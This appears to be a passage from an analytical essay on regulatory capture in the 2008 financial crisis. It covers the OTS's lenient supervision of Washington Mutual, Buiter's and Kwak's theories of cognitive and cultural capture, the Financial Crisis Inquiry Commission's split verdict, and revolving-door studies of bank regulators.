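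In the best-known criticism from inside the agency, an examiner called stated-income loans "a flawed product that can't be fixed". He wrote this in an email in October 2008, after the bank had failed, so it is weak evidence of what OTS staff were saying in time to help.

Two emails from 2007 about no-income, no-asset loans are better evidence. Lenders made these loans without asking what the borrower earned or owned. In March an OTS policy official wrote that all the agencies considered such loans unsafe and unsound, because the lender was relying entirely on the value of the house. In May an OTS official pointed out that Washington Mutual was making many loans without documents, although these were unsafe under the agency's own policy. The OTS's West Region, which supervised the bank, continued to allow the loans, and one of its officials dismissed the policy official as a "lone ranger".

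Examiners, as well as their bosses, were sometimes lenient with the bank. Carter, who ran the examinations, often defended the bank's pace. In May 2006 one of the bank's managers persuaded the OTS to soften a finding on underwriting from a "criticism" to a "recommendation", and a colleague at the bank celebrated that the manager had got the agency to "see the light". Still, regional or national managers at the OTS set the final ratings, with years of critical reports available to them.

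### Keeping the FDIC out

The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits, so it had good reason to want its own examiners there. In June 2005 its staff wrote a memo on what a housing bubble could do to the bank. Until then the FDIC and the OTS had worked together fairly well. In January 2006 the head of the OTS's West Region passed on a new instruction that there be "absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams," which included Washington Mutual's because the bank was rated 2.

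That summer the FDIC's examiner at the bank lost access to its electronic files during an office move. The OTS promised several times to restore it but did not do so until November. In 2007 the OTS let FDIC staff join the examination but would not let them read individual mortgage files, which they wanted to check against the new guidance. George Doerr, a senior FDIC official in San Francisco, had offered to have his examiners sit beside the OTS examiners and share the work.

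The OTS had some basis for refusing. Under a 2002 agreement among the agencies, the FDIC generally had to show that a bank was in trouble, or likely to be soon, before it could do its own examination. Rymer called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out whether the bank was in trouble. John Reich, who ran the OTS from 2005, also argued that a second regulator would confuse the bank and that news of FDIC examiners might alarm depositors, though he admitted that he could have let the examiners in.

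The FDIC could also have done more. It had the legal power to take enforcement action against the bank on its own but considered the procedure too cumbersome, and one senior official told Senate staff that using it would have been an "act of war" against the other agencies. The FDIC later estimated that the bank's failure could have cost its insurance fund $41.5 billion of the roughly $45 billion it held.

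### The last year

Washington Mutual lost $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007 and another $1 billion in the next. In February 2008 the OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3. The bank then drafted its own board resolution promising to improve, but the resolution dealt with its short-term need for cash, not its lending. Two regional managers objected that the resolution required no specific corrections. Darrel Dochow, who had become head of the OTS's West Region in September 2007, approved it anyway.

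In July Reich decided that the bank should sign a memorandum of understanding, a stronger but still informal agreement. He apologized to its chief executive, Kerry Killinger, for telling him by email. He wrote that the OTS almost always required such an agreement from a bank rated 3, and that "if someone were looking over our shoulders" they would be surprised this bank did not have one. The FDIC wanted the agreement to make the bank raise $5 billion, but the OTS thought the FDIC's model was flawed, and the two agencies settled on a contingency plan for raising capital. The OTS also dropped an outside review of the board's oversight because the bank asked it to. One of Reich's own senior officials called the draft "another example of a benign supervisory document". The OTS signed the memorandum on September 7.

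IndyMac, another West Coast thrift that specialized in risky mortgages, received new capital in May 2008. Thorson found that Dochow, the head of the West Region, had let it record the money as if it had arrived by March 31. That kept IndyMac in the highest capital category for the quarter, so it did not need the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with banks. The OTS closed IndyMac on July 11, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion. Confidence in mortgages cannot explain Dochow's decision, because he changed the date of a payment, not an estimate of risk. He may have feared starting a run, but Thorson does not report his reasons. The OTS put Dochow on leave after Thorson's office exposed the backdating, and he later retired.

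Washington Mutual's customers withdrew roughly $9 billion after IndyMac closed. In August the FDIC pressed the OTS to lower the bank's rating to 4, which Reich called an error based on fear. When Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, told the bank about the disagreement, Reich wrote, "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman." After Lehman Brothers failed, depositors withdrew another $16.7 billion in eight days. The OTS agreed to the lower rating on September 18 and closed the bank a week later. JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion, and the insurance fund lost nothing.

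### The officials' defence

Reich's best argument was that the loans had a good record. He testified that West Coast thrifts had made option ARMs and stated-income loans for more than 20 years with very small losses. He had spent 25 years in banking, and lending without documents was "anathema" to him, but he set his instincts aside because of this record and came to regret it. Like the two former bankers among the Fed's governors, he was more suspicious of the new mortgages than a simple account of industry influence would predict. His argument was weak because the borrowers had changed, so the earlier losses were little evidence of how the later loans would perform. Dochow testified that stated-income loans began as a product for self-employed people with high incomes, and that lenders later offered them to customers for whom they were unsuitable.

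Reich also said that the bank failed because of a run, not a lack of capital. The SEC had said the same about Bear Stearns, and here too it was true on paper, since Washington Mutual met its capital requirements until the day it closed. John Corston, who oversaw large banks at the FDIC, replied that bad loans had caused the run. Reich pointed out that the law made thrifts keep two-thirds of their assets in loans tied to property, which explains why the bank had so many mortgages but not why it had bad ones.

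In May 2007 Reich told his staff that Killinger wanted to have lunch, adding, "He's my largest constituent assetwise." Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, took this as proof that the OTS had forgotten whom it worked for. Reich said he had picked up the word "constituent" during 12 years on Capitol Hill and used it for thrifts of any size. His explanation is plausible, and the word alone proves little. His apologetic email of July 2008 is more revealing, because by then the bank was losing billions and he knew he was treating it more gently than usual.

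Dochow said the OTS matched its actions to how confident it was that a bank would correct its problems, and that a simple request often worked. This approach is sensible for a bank that keeps its promises. Carter said Washington Mutual had made steady progress, but when Levin pressed him, he agreed that the bank had been "ineffective" in reducing its errors to a satisfactory level.

### Fees, rivalry or belief

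OTS examiners had found weak underwriting and weak risk controls at Washington Mutual by 2003, and they reported the bank's risky products soon after it began to push them in 2005, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened. The OTS also had enough examiners, though the SEC may have had too few. By 2007 the OTS was spending more than 31,000 hours a year on Washington Mutual, the equivalent of 15 full-time staff.

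The officials did hold some beliefs that suited the bank. They thought a profitable bank could not be in much danger, and that selling a loan passed most of its risk to the buyer, though Dochow testified that the OTS had looked at the risk of loans the bank might have to buy back. Even if selling loans did remove most of the risk, the OTS should have worried, because Washington Mutual still owned $59 billion of option ARMs at the end of 2007.

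But the agency's own interests could explain much of what looks like sympathy. A thrift could change its charter and take its fees to another regulator. Thorson does not report that Washington Mutual threatened to do this, but its fees made up so much of the OTS's budget that it hardly needed to. Reich testified that the OTS had been under threat of abolition since its creation in 1989, and Congress voted to abolish it a few months later. An agency under that threat had reason to defend the thrifts' favourite product against the OCC, and its own jurisdiction against the FDIC, even if its officials felt no sympathy for bankers. An FDIC employee wrote in April 2008 that the OTS "at all levels" knew about Washington Mutual's "political clout" within the agency.

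When Levin asked why regulators hesitated, Thorson said he did not know, but suggested that they might have grown too close to the banks or that fees might have played a part. His office had seen the same hesitation at the OCC, which was also funded by fees. Rymer, whose agency did not charge banks for examinations, said he had seen enforcement actions in many of his 56 reviews of failed banks. This fits the idea that fees made supervisors timid, although the comparison is rough and rests on two inspectors' impressions. Fees cannot be the whole explanation, however. The FDIC did not challenge Washington Mutual's rating of 2, even though its own analysts saw more risk there than the OTS did and a worse rating would have increased the insurance premiums it collected.

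## 2008 to 2013: the diagnosis of cognitive and cultural capture

In August 2008, a month before Washington Mutual failed, the economist Willem Buiter offered an explanation for regulators' leniency toward banks that did not involve fees or jobs. Buiter taught at the London School of Economics and had once sat on the committee that sets British interest rates. He presented his paper at Jackson Hole, where Rajan had spoken three years earlier, and some of the officials he was criticizing were in the audience.

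Buiter (2008), in *Central banks and financial crises*, compared how the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England had handled the first year of the crisis. He thought the Bank of England had handled the immediate emergency worst, because it failed to act properly in the early months, and the Fed had done worst at steadying the economy and making the next crisis less likely. He blamed the Fed's performance partly on "cognitive regulatory capture". By this he meant that Fed officials had absorbed Wall Street's aims, fears and picture of reality "as if by osmosis", without bribery or blackmail, so that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears".

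Buiter preferred to explain capture by social psychology and the behavior of small groups, rather than by the usual contrast between organized industries and a scattered public. But he did not work out how regulators absorbed the views of the industry they oversaw.

### Buiter's evidence

Buiter argued that the Fed had repeatedly helped financial firms on easier terms than it needed to, although better options were available at the time. These were some of his examples:

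- In the first year of the crisis the Fed cut its interest rate by 3.25 percentage points, which he thought was far too much.
- When it lent to securities dealers, it let the clearing bank that acted for the borrower decide what the collateral was worth.
- It lowered the penalty on its emergency loans to banks from 1 percentage point to 0.25. Buiter thought no bank's survival depended on this, so the cut was simply a gift to shareholders.
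- It took on $29 billion of risk to rescue Bear Stearns, whose shareholders still got $10 a share. It also began lending to other investment banks without making them accept the regulation that commercial banks accept in return.

Buiter was most critical of the Fed's rate cut in January 2008. On January 21, a US holiday, European share prices fell sharply. The Fed held an unscheduled meeting and announced a cut of 0.75 percentage points the next day, outside normal hours. The only prompt Buiter could find for the cut was the fall in share prices and the fear that it would spread. Part of the fall may have come from the French bank Société Générale selling off a trader's positions, apparently without the Fed's knowledge.

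A central bank that cared nothing for Wall Street might also cut rates when shares fall, because falling shares make people poorer, discourage companies from investing, and may be an early sign of a recession. Buiter acknowledged this but argued that the Fed had cut by more than these effects could justify in 1998, after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and again in 2008. This was his reading of the history, and he offered no statistical test.

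Buiter's comparison of the Fed with the ECB and the Bank of England is suggestive, because only the Fed supervised banks. But it covers just three institutions, and their legal goals differed. As Buiter explained, the ECB and the Bank of England had to put stable prices first, while the Fed had to weigh prices against employment. The Fed would therefore have had reason to cut rates further in a downturn even without any influence from bankers. The ECB also had looser rating requirements for collateral than the Fed, although it did not supervise banks.

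The conference discussion was mostly about whether the Fed's policies had been right. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chairman who had defended Rajan in 2005, was one of Buiter's two formal commentators. Blinder's *Central Banks and Financial Crises* (2008) noted that the financial community had praised the Fed and that Buiter treated this praise as a symptom of the problem. Such praise is weak evidence either way, since bankers would also praise a central bank that had saved the economy. According to Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008), which relays press reports, Blinder called the Fed's performance "pretty good" given the size of the crisis. He compared the Fed to the Dutch boy with his finger in the dike, and said Buiter would let the dike burst. Fed governor Frederic Mishkin complained of "a lot of unguided missiles" and said research on monetary policy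 supported acting more aggressively. Buiter replied that the value of this was not at all obvious to him.

Naked Capitalism, which agreed with Buiter, pointed out that the Fed could be too close to Wall Street and still have made the right decisions. Later events weakened Buiter's argument about interest rates. By December the economy was shrinking fast, inflation had disappeared, and the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero. The Fed had also left its rate unchanged the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, when officials who panicked whenever Wall Street did would be expected to cut it.

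His complaints about the terms of the rescues are more convincing, since the firms and their shareholders gave up little in return for public support. But the Fed could not have adopted all of his alternatives on its own. For example, he wanted a special procedure for winding up a failed investment bank, like the one the FDIC had for commercial banks, but only Congress could have created it.

### From the crisis back to the boom

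Buiter's examples were mainly rate cuts and rescues, but others soon used the idea to explain why officials had been so lenient before the crisis. Kwak quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz's view that "mindsets can be shaped by people you associate with". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, talked to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in November 2010. He used "cognitive capture" to describe regulators' tendency to work with a firm to solve problems instead of enforcing the existing rules.

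Turner's description fits the OTS well, since its examiners spent five years asking Washington Mutual to lend more carefully. But he was describing supervisors' behavior, not the beliefs that Buiter described. The OTS's examiners knew that the bank's underwriting was poor. A supervisor can choose cooperation because it usually works, or to avoid conflict, without coming to share the bank's view of the world.

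Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, put more weight on Wall Street's prestige. In their book *13 Bankers* (2010), he and Kwak argued that the belief that unrestricted finance is always good for society had become "cultural capital", an idea people adopt partly for the prestige it brings. If they were right, an official who doubted a new financial product risked looking unsophisticated as well as mistaken. Freeland's remark about "Luddite rules" and Summers's use of the same word about Rajan's paper hint at this worry. But two uses of one word are weak evidence, and Summers was not a regulator at the time.

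### Kwak's theory

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, turned these suggestions into a theory in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He began with the two usual accounts of regulators, in which they either serve themselves or do what they think is right. Both accounts assume that regulators choose rationally, and neither explains where their ideas of what is right come from. Kwak argued that they pick up some of these ideas from the people they deal with, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

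He called this cultural capture. It is "cultural" because it works through unstated shared assumptions, and "capture" because it can lead to the same policies as bribery. He identified three ways it works: people are more likely to adopt the views of those they see as members of their own group, those they look up to, and those they know. Suppose an agency employee meets a lawyer for an investment bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children are at school together. Each of these facts could, on its own, make the employee a little more receptive to the lawyer's argument.

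Cultural capture can also make it easier for officials to serve themselves. Few of them think of themselves as trading favors for a future job. An official who thinks banks harm their customers will feel uncomfortable siding with banks, but one who believes that free markets help everybody can do so with a clear conscience while improving his or her career prospects. Cultural capture may also last longer than ordinary capture, because a sincere believer, unlike an official who sides with an industry for money, would not change sides for a better offer.

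### Identity

Psychologists have found that people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In a "minimal group" experiment, researchers divide strangers at random or by a trivial characteristic and then have them make decisions about one another. In one study, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that people gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, and were more likely to reward fellow members and less likely to punish them.

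The effect also appears in groups outside the laboratory. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier studied trainee officers whom the Swiss army had assigned to platoons at random. The trainees were more trusting and more honest with members of their own platoon than with members of other platoons. Random assignment matters because friends usually have a lot in common, which might be the real reason they trust each other.

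In Kwak's account, identity influences a regulator in two ways. First, he may feel closer to bankers than to the people who borrow from them, and so trust the bankers' information more. Second, his view of his job affects which arguments persuade him. Someone who sees himself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to a bank's argument about costs than someone who sees himself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. Here Kwak relied on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think someone in their position should.

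Kwak thought both effects favored banks. So many officials moved between the agencies and the industry that regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers. Hardly anyone joined a banking agency to protect consumers, either. Kwak told the online publication ProMarket that most banking regulators thought their mission was to protect banks and help capital flow freely, which was close to what the banks wanted.

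His most vivid example is from 2010, when staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial firm. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person answered, and named the agency that regulated the bank. This is only one anecdote, and the speaker may just have meant that he or she worked in the building.

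The former bankers Bies, Olson and Reich do not fit the theory well, since all three had doubts about the new mortgages. Kwak could reply that people belong to several groups at once, and that a former banker may identify as a regulator, or as an old-fashioned banker who dislikes the new kind. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always find an identity that explains a person's views after the fact.

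### Status

People also treat those with high status better, however they got it. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars". The participants believed that the stars had earned the title through the quiz, but the choice was effectively random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Players offered more money to stars than to the others.

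Kwak noted that players may have thought people who are good at quizzes deserved more or were more likely to reject a low offer. But high-status players also did better in other experiments, where everyone could see that status was assigned by chance. People also copy those they look up to. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to follow the example of high-status participants who donated first, and that the reverse was less common.

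Banks had several kinds of status before 2008. Officials in Washington and New York could see how much money bankers were making. Books and films such as *The Bonfire of the Vanities* and *Wall Street* had made finance glamorous even while criticizing it. At the peak, about 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work took jobs in finance. The field also had academic prestige because some of its leading theorists had won Nobel prizes in economics.

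Kwak thought this prestige mattered when regulators had to decide whether to let banks use VaR models. He imagined an official who has to choose between two theories but does not understand the mathematics. The old theory is obviously wrong, since it treats every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every company loan. The new one is largely untested, but famous economists support it. Relying on the experts is sensible in this position, and it also makes the official feel up to date.

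The example is simplified, because the agencies adopted VaR for trading risks but kept the fixed weight for mortgages. Academic prestige was also on both sides, since Hellwig, Daníelsson and the other early critics of the models were academics. Status may explain why these critics got less attention than the banks, but supervisors also had practical reasons to prefer the models and had stated those reasons openly.

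### Relationships

The third and most familiar mechanism is that it's harder to act against people you know, especially if you'll see them again. In November 2009 the blogger Steve Randy Waldman went to a meeting with senior Treasury officials, where guests got nothing except cookies. He wrote afterward that he had left more sympathetic to the officials, and so had "been corrupted, a little".

Edward Glaeser and three colleagues used a trust game to test how acquaintance affects college students' behavior. The first player sends money to the second, the experimenter adds to it, and the second decides how much to return, with no financial reason to return anything. The amount returned depended partly on how closely the two players were connected. First players with higher social status also got more back.

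Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found a similar effect among supermarket cashiers. A cashier's speed depended on how fast the cashiers directly behind her were working, because they could see her. The effect disappeared if their shifts seldom overlapped. Kwak concluded that people care about the opinions of observers they expect to see again.

This describes a resident examiner's job fairly well and helps explain why one of the New York Fed's supervisors said capture could begin within weeks, long before anyone had a job offer. Consumer groups could in principle build relationships with regulators too, but they rarely had the staff to visit an agency month after month. Even in 2011, after the crisis had made finance a public issue, the head of the CFTC said that more than 90 percent of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

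### *Smiley v. Citibank*

Kwak opened his chapter with a case that shows how hard it is to separate these influences from other factors. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over her credit card late fees, which she said broke California law. Under federal law, a national bank only had to follow the interest rules of the state where it was located, and Citibank had put its credit card business in South Dakota because the rules there suited it. The outcome therefore depended on whether a late fee counted as interest.

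During the case, the OCC, which supervised Citibank, proposed a regulation saying that it was. Twenty-five states and several consumer groups supported Smiley before the Supreme Court, while fifteen other states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported the bank. In 1996 the Court ruled for Citibank and deferred to the OCC's definition, although it recognized that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the regulation.

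Kwak suggested that officials who saw themselves as stewards of efficient markets would have liked the bank's position. But he also explained how they could have reached it honestly. A bank that can't charge late fees may charge every customer more interest, and following 50 sets of state rules costs money. The OCC might also have been giving its best reading of the statute.

There is also a financial explanation, since the OCC was funded by fees and a national charter is worth more to a bank if it protects the bank from state law. The case therefore shows an agency helping a bank it supervised, but gives little evidence of why. The same is true of the OCC's 2004 rules on state law. The OCC received more than 2,700 comments on the proposals in 2003. Most of the letters that were not form letters opposed the proposals, and the OCC changed some details but kept the substance.

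### Information and the economists

The law professor Wendy Wagner described "information capture", a way an industry can influence regulators without money or friendship. American agencies have to consider everything submitted on a proposed rule, so a company can overwhelm an agency with complicated material. Officials cannot read it all carefully, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting the source they know best. Kwak therefore thought that cultural capture would matter most when an issue was complicated and the agency had few people to work on it. The SEC was in this position, with three people monitoring each investment bank.

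The political scientist Nolan McCarty's work suggests that an agency may learn more from a firm's behavior when the two have similar preferences, because a firm has less reason to hide things from a regulator that wants roughly what it wants. An agency may therefore have to choose between being independent and being well informed, and the choice is hardest in a technical industry where only the firms have the information.

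Regulators could seek advice from independent economists to counter capture, but Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry can capture academics too. Kwak told ProMarket that companies probably influence researchers less through money than through access to data, which economists need to publish. He also accused think tanks of "idea laundering", or presenting an industry's arguments under a more respectable name.

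This matters for the Fed's rate-setting committee, whose ideas came mainly from universities, because banks could have influenced the universities first. That is possible for the economics of derivatives and efficient markets. It is much less plausible for the macroeconomic models that had almost no banks in them, since bankers had no obvious reason to lobby for those.

### Conditions and timing

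Kwak acknowledged that friendship and admiration have always existed in government, so they cannot by themselves explain why regulators became more lenient in the 1990s. He argued that changes in finance had made these influences more powerful. New products kept raising questions that existing law did not cover, and officials found it harder to judge proposals on their merits. Lobbying had grown since the 1970s, and bankers' pay had pulled far ahead of officials' salaries.

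More generally, he expected cultural capture to be strong under these conditions:

- Regulators and the industry's representatives are similar kinds of people.
- The industry has a social purpose that regulators can believe in.
- It has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
- Regulators and people in the industry have many social connections.
- The issues are technical, and it is unclear who would gain from each policy.

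Banks before 2008 met all five. Their social purpose was wider home ownership, which both the Clinton and Bush administrations supported. Kwak also thought an industry would turn to cultural means when the law or public scrutiny made it harder to win influence with money. If so, strict rules on bribery and gifts could make cultural capture more common, although they would still be worth having.

In the ProMarket interview he added that it matters whether anyone powerful opposes the industry. Few people opposed the banks during the housing boom. Asked about technology companies, he said that cultural capture was likely there too, because people saw the industry as the future and its work was hard to understand. But large telephone and cable companies opposed the technology companies on some issues, such as the rules for internet traffic.

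### Whether it can be proved

None of these experiments involved a regulator deciding on a rule. Most measured small acts of generosity or trust, often between strangers. A capital rule takes years and passes through lawyers, senior officials, other agencies and public comment, any of which could cancel out one person's sympathy for a banker. But if a random label can change how strangers treat each other within an hour, years of working together might have a much larger effect. The experiments make cultural capture believable, but they can't show how much it mattered at the Fed or the SEC.

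The more serious difficulty is that officials may have been honestly persuaded that deregulation was right. Many economists thought financial markets worked well, conservative think tanks and media supported that view, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who already wanted less regulation. Greenspan had held his views since the 1960s. Officials who had never felt flattered by a banker's company could have supported the same policies. In a January 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak admitted that the hard part of writing his paper had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In the published chapter, he did not claim that culture was the main cause of deregulation, and he wrote that in most cases nobody would be able to prove it was decisive.

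He replied that we should take cultural capture seriously anyway. Everyone knows that people are influenced by their friends and by those they admire, and industries have an incentive to exploit this. If governments guard only against bribes and jobs because those are easier to observe, industries can still influence regulators socially. This is a good argument for precautions that take little effort, such as having someone inside an agency argue the opposite case. It is a much weaker argument for the historical claim that cultural capture helped cause the crisis, because a risk can be worth guarding against even if it played no part in 2008.

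In his chapter, Kwak treats cultural capture as a strategy that interest groups can use, but he told ProMarket that it was "not conspiratorial" and was partly a natural side effect of the way business is done. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry, so a side effect does not count. Their definition would cover a bank that hires a regulator's old colleague to win the regulator over, but not a regulator who admires bankers without any encouragement.

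In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) again "completely" conceded the problem of proof, since regulators always have several reasons for a decision and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. But sometimes, he wrote, the evidence "just hits you between the eyes", as he thought it did in emails from the SEC's investigation of Abacus, a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had put together. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives at the bank, and his superiors had disagreed. One of them, Reid Muoio, who led the team that investigated complex mortgage securities, had argued for restraint in an email that described defendants in such cases as good people who had done one bad thing. Kidney had warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored these investments.

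The emails are better evidence than any laboratory game because they show an official's sympathy for defendants in a real case. Kidney's warning also shows that someone inside the agency recognized the danger at the time. Kwak suggested that Kidney's colleagues wanted to feel part of Wall Street's sophisticated club, but this is a guess about their motives. He also accepted that the SEC might have lost the broader case, and said he could not judge. A lawyer who expects to lose has a good reason to bring a narrower case, even if he has no sympathy for bankers.

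## 2009 to 2026: testing cultural capture against rival explanations

Because cultural capture is hard to prove, as Kwak conceded, a single case such as Abacus will never settle much. Comparing many officials or banks can do better, but only if the results could also have counted against cultural capture. Wallach gives an example that fails this condition in *What Is Regulatory Capture*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book. Susan Webb Yackee, a contributor to the book, inferred capture at the Department of Transportation because business participated heavily in rulemaking and repeatedly got what it wanted. Wallach objected that her data would look the same if business had simply won the argument.

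### Four other explanations

The oldest rival explanation is material interest. If officials depend on banks for fees, jobs or political protection, that dependence could explain their behavior regardless of their beliefs. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) cites two findings that fit this view. Kroszner and Strahan found that American states loosened their limits on bank branches later where small banks made up more of the industry. Igan, Mishra and Tressel found that lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage issues also made riskier loans and sold more of them on. Ideas alone can't easily explain the branching result, because a theory should not be less convincing in a state with many small banks. But material interest is less able to explain the Federal Reserve's behavior, because the Fed did not need the banks' fees.

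Elected politicians may also have wanted light regulation, in which case officials who supplied it were doing their job. Two chapters that Wallach discusses make this argument about other industries. Gordon and Hafer argue that mine safety inspectors were gentler when voters had chosen a pro-business government, a pattern they call "conditional forbearance". Carrigan studied the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. He shows that a broad public consensus supported the agency's preference for producing more energy, even though some of its officials had taken bribes and gifts, which looks like plain capture.

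The same argument works well for finance. Congress exempted derivatives from regulation in 2000, and presidents of both parties reappointed Greenspan, who had never hidden his views. If politics was the cause, more independent supervisors would not have changed much. However, Veltrop and de Haan also cite evidence that the industry's campaign contributions influenced votes in Congress on financial regulation. A president's wishes also can't easily explain why the OTS and the FDIC disagreed so sharply about Washington Mutual under the same president.

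A third possibility is that nearly everyone made the same mistake. Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argued this in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011). They noted that banks mostly bought mortgage securities with the top rating, AAA. Bankers who knowingly gambled for bonuses should have preferred AA securities, which paid more and had the same 20 percent risk weight under the recourse rule. Friedman and Kraus concluded that the bankers thought they were being safe, and that regulators had spread the error by writing one theory of risk into rules for every bank. On this account, the mistake passed from regulators to banks, which is the reverse of what happens in capture.

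Their argument explains the purchase of AAA securities well. It explains much less about the OTS, whose examiners reported Washington Mutual's bad lending for five years, or the SEC, whose staff knew that Bear Stearns had exceeded its own limits on mortgages. These officials knew about the problem but underestimated how bad the losses would be.

Finally, regulators may have lacked the legal power to act, as Cox said of the SEC. Nobody had a procedure for winding up a failing investment bank, and the Federal Reserve could not routinely examine independent mortgage lenders. Baxter adds that Congress often gives regulators huge tasks without the money to carry them out, so understaffed agencies have to depend on the industry for information. This explanation requires no bad motives or foolish beliefs, but it applies only where an official tried to act and could not, or had good reason to think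 that trying was useless.

### The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

Members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, disagreed about these explanations. The six chosen by Democrats supported its January 2011 report, and the four chosen by Republicans dissented.

The majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. "The sentries were not at their posts", they wrote, largely because of widespread faith that markets would correct themselves and financial firms would police themselves. They rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked the power to act. In their view, the SEC could have required more capital at the investment banks and the Federal Reserve could have set sensible mortgage standards, but "they chose not to use" their power. The majority added that regulators could have asked for any authority they lacked.

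This verdict comes close to describing cultural capture, but the majority also blamed the industry's lobbying and a political climate that discouraged regulation, and did not try to separate the three causes. One of the six members of the majority was Brooksley Born, who had lost the argument over derivatives in 1998 and so had a personal stake in the answer.

Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that several other countries had housing bubbles, and that large firms failed in both America and Europe under very different regulators. This is a good objection to blaming one weak American agency, but a weaker objection to blaming shared ideas, because the Basel rules spread those ideas across borders and Turner had seen cognitive capture in London.

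Peter Wallison dissented separately. He blamed government housing policy, especially the targets that pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to finance loans to lower-income borrowers, and counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages by 2008. His explanation also rests on political choice, but he thought politicians had interfered too much. The majority replied that, among borrowers with similarly weak credit scores, 6.2 percent of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those private firms had securitized. The worst lending had therefore happened mostly outside the two companies.

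The explanations differ in what they would lead one to find:

| Explanation | Who was wrong | Who dissented | When staff changed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural capture | Officials closest to the industry | People with few ties to bankers | Recruits from industry stayed sympathetic, and old colleagues kept their influence |
| Material interest | Perhaps nobody, since officials could know the risk and ignore it | People whose agency or career did not depend on the banks | Lenient officials got the good jobs |
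| Political choice | Elected leaders and the officials they appointed | Career staff and political opponents | Little difference |
| Shared error | Nearly everyone, including bankers investing their own money | A few people of all kinds | Little difference |
| Missing powers | Perhaps nobody | Officials who wanted to act and could not | Little difference |

No single explanation fits all the known dissenters. Rajan was an academic with no bank to protect, but Bies and Olson were former bankers. The FDIC's staff had an insurance fund to defend, which fits the material interest explanation. At the OTS, a policy official objected to the no-income loans that the regional office supervising Washington Mutual allowed, which fits the explanation based on closeness to the bank. With so few people, almost any pattern could be due to chance, so the larger studies of officials' careers are a better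 test.

### Jobs and leniency

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a professional networking site to collect 34,064 career histories covering 1988 to 2013. Each person had worked at some point for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking regulator. The researchers reasoned that if officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when their agency was strict. They measured strictness by the number of severe public actions, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, that an agency took in each state and year.

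Lucca and colleagues found that more officials left when enforcement was heavy, and many more arrived. If officials were going easy on banks to win jobs there, fewer should have left in those periods. The researchers suggest instead that officials learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to banks, which they call "regulatory schooling". This can also do harm, since it gives officials a reason to favor complicated rules.

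The result counts against a simple trade, but the authors call their evidence "admittedly naïve". They compared totals, so a few officials could have done favors without changing the pattern. Agencies also issue more orders when banks are in trouble, and a bank in trouble has more use for a former regulator. The data don't cover what officials believed, so they don't test cultural capture.

Their figures on tenure matter for anyone who wants to close the revolving door. The median stay was six years, and officials with graduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88 percent of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

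Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the firms that hired former regulators, using senior executives' careers from 2001 to 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 31 percent of the 994 listed financial firms in their sample had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent more than its industry's, so investors thought hiring former regulators would benefit the firm.

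Shive and Forster found that in the quarter after a firm hired someone from its own regulator, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. The firm's leverage fell too, partly because it paid smaller dividends. Neither fell when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. They also found "scant evidence" of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after a hire. They think firms often hire former regulators to reduce their risks, perhaps because the agency has told them to.

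This evidence favors the expertise explanation over a trade of leniency for jobs, but it has a large gap because Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, and most bank supervision is confidential. Their data would not have included Washington Mutual's rating of 2, for example. They conclude only that any trading of favors "is not flagrant".

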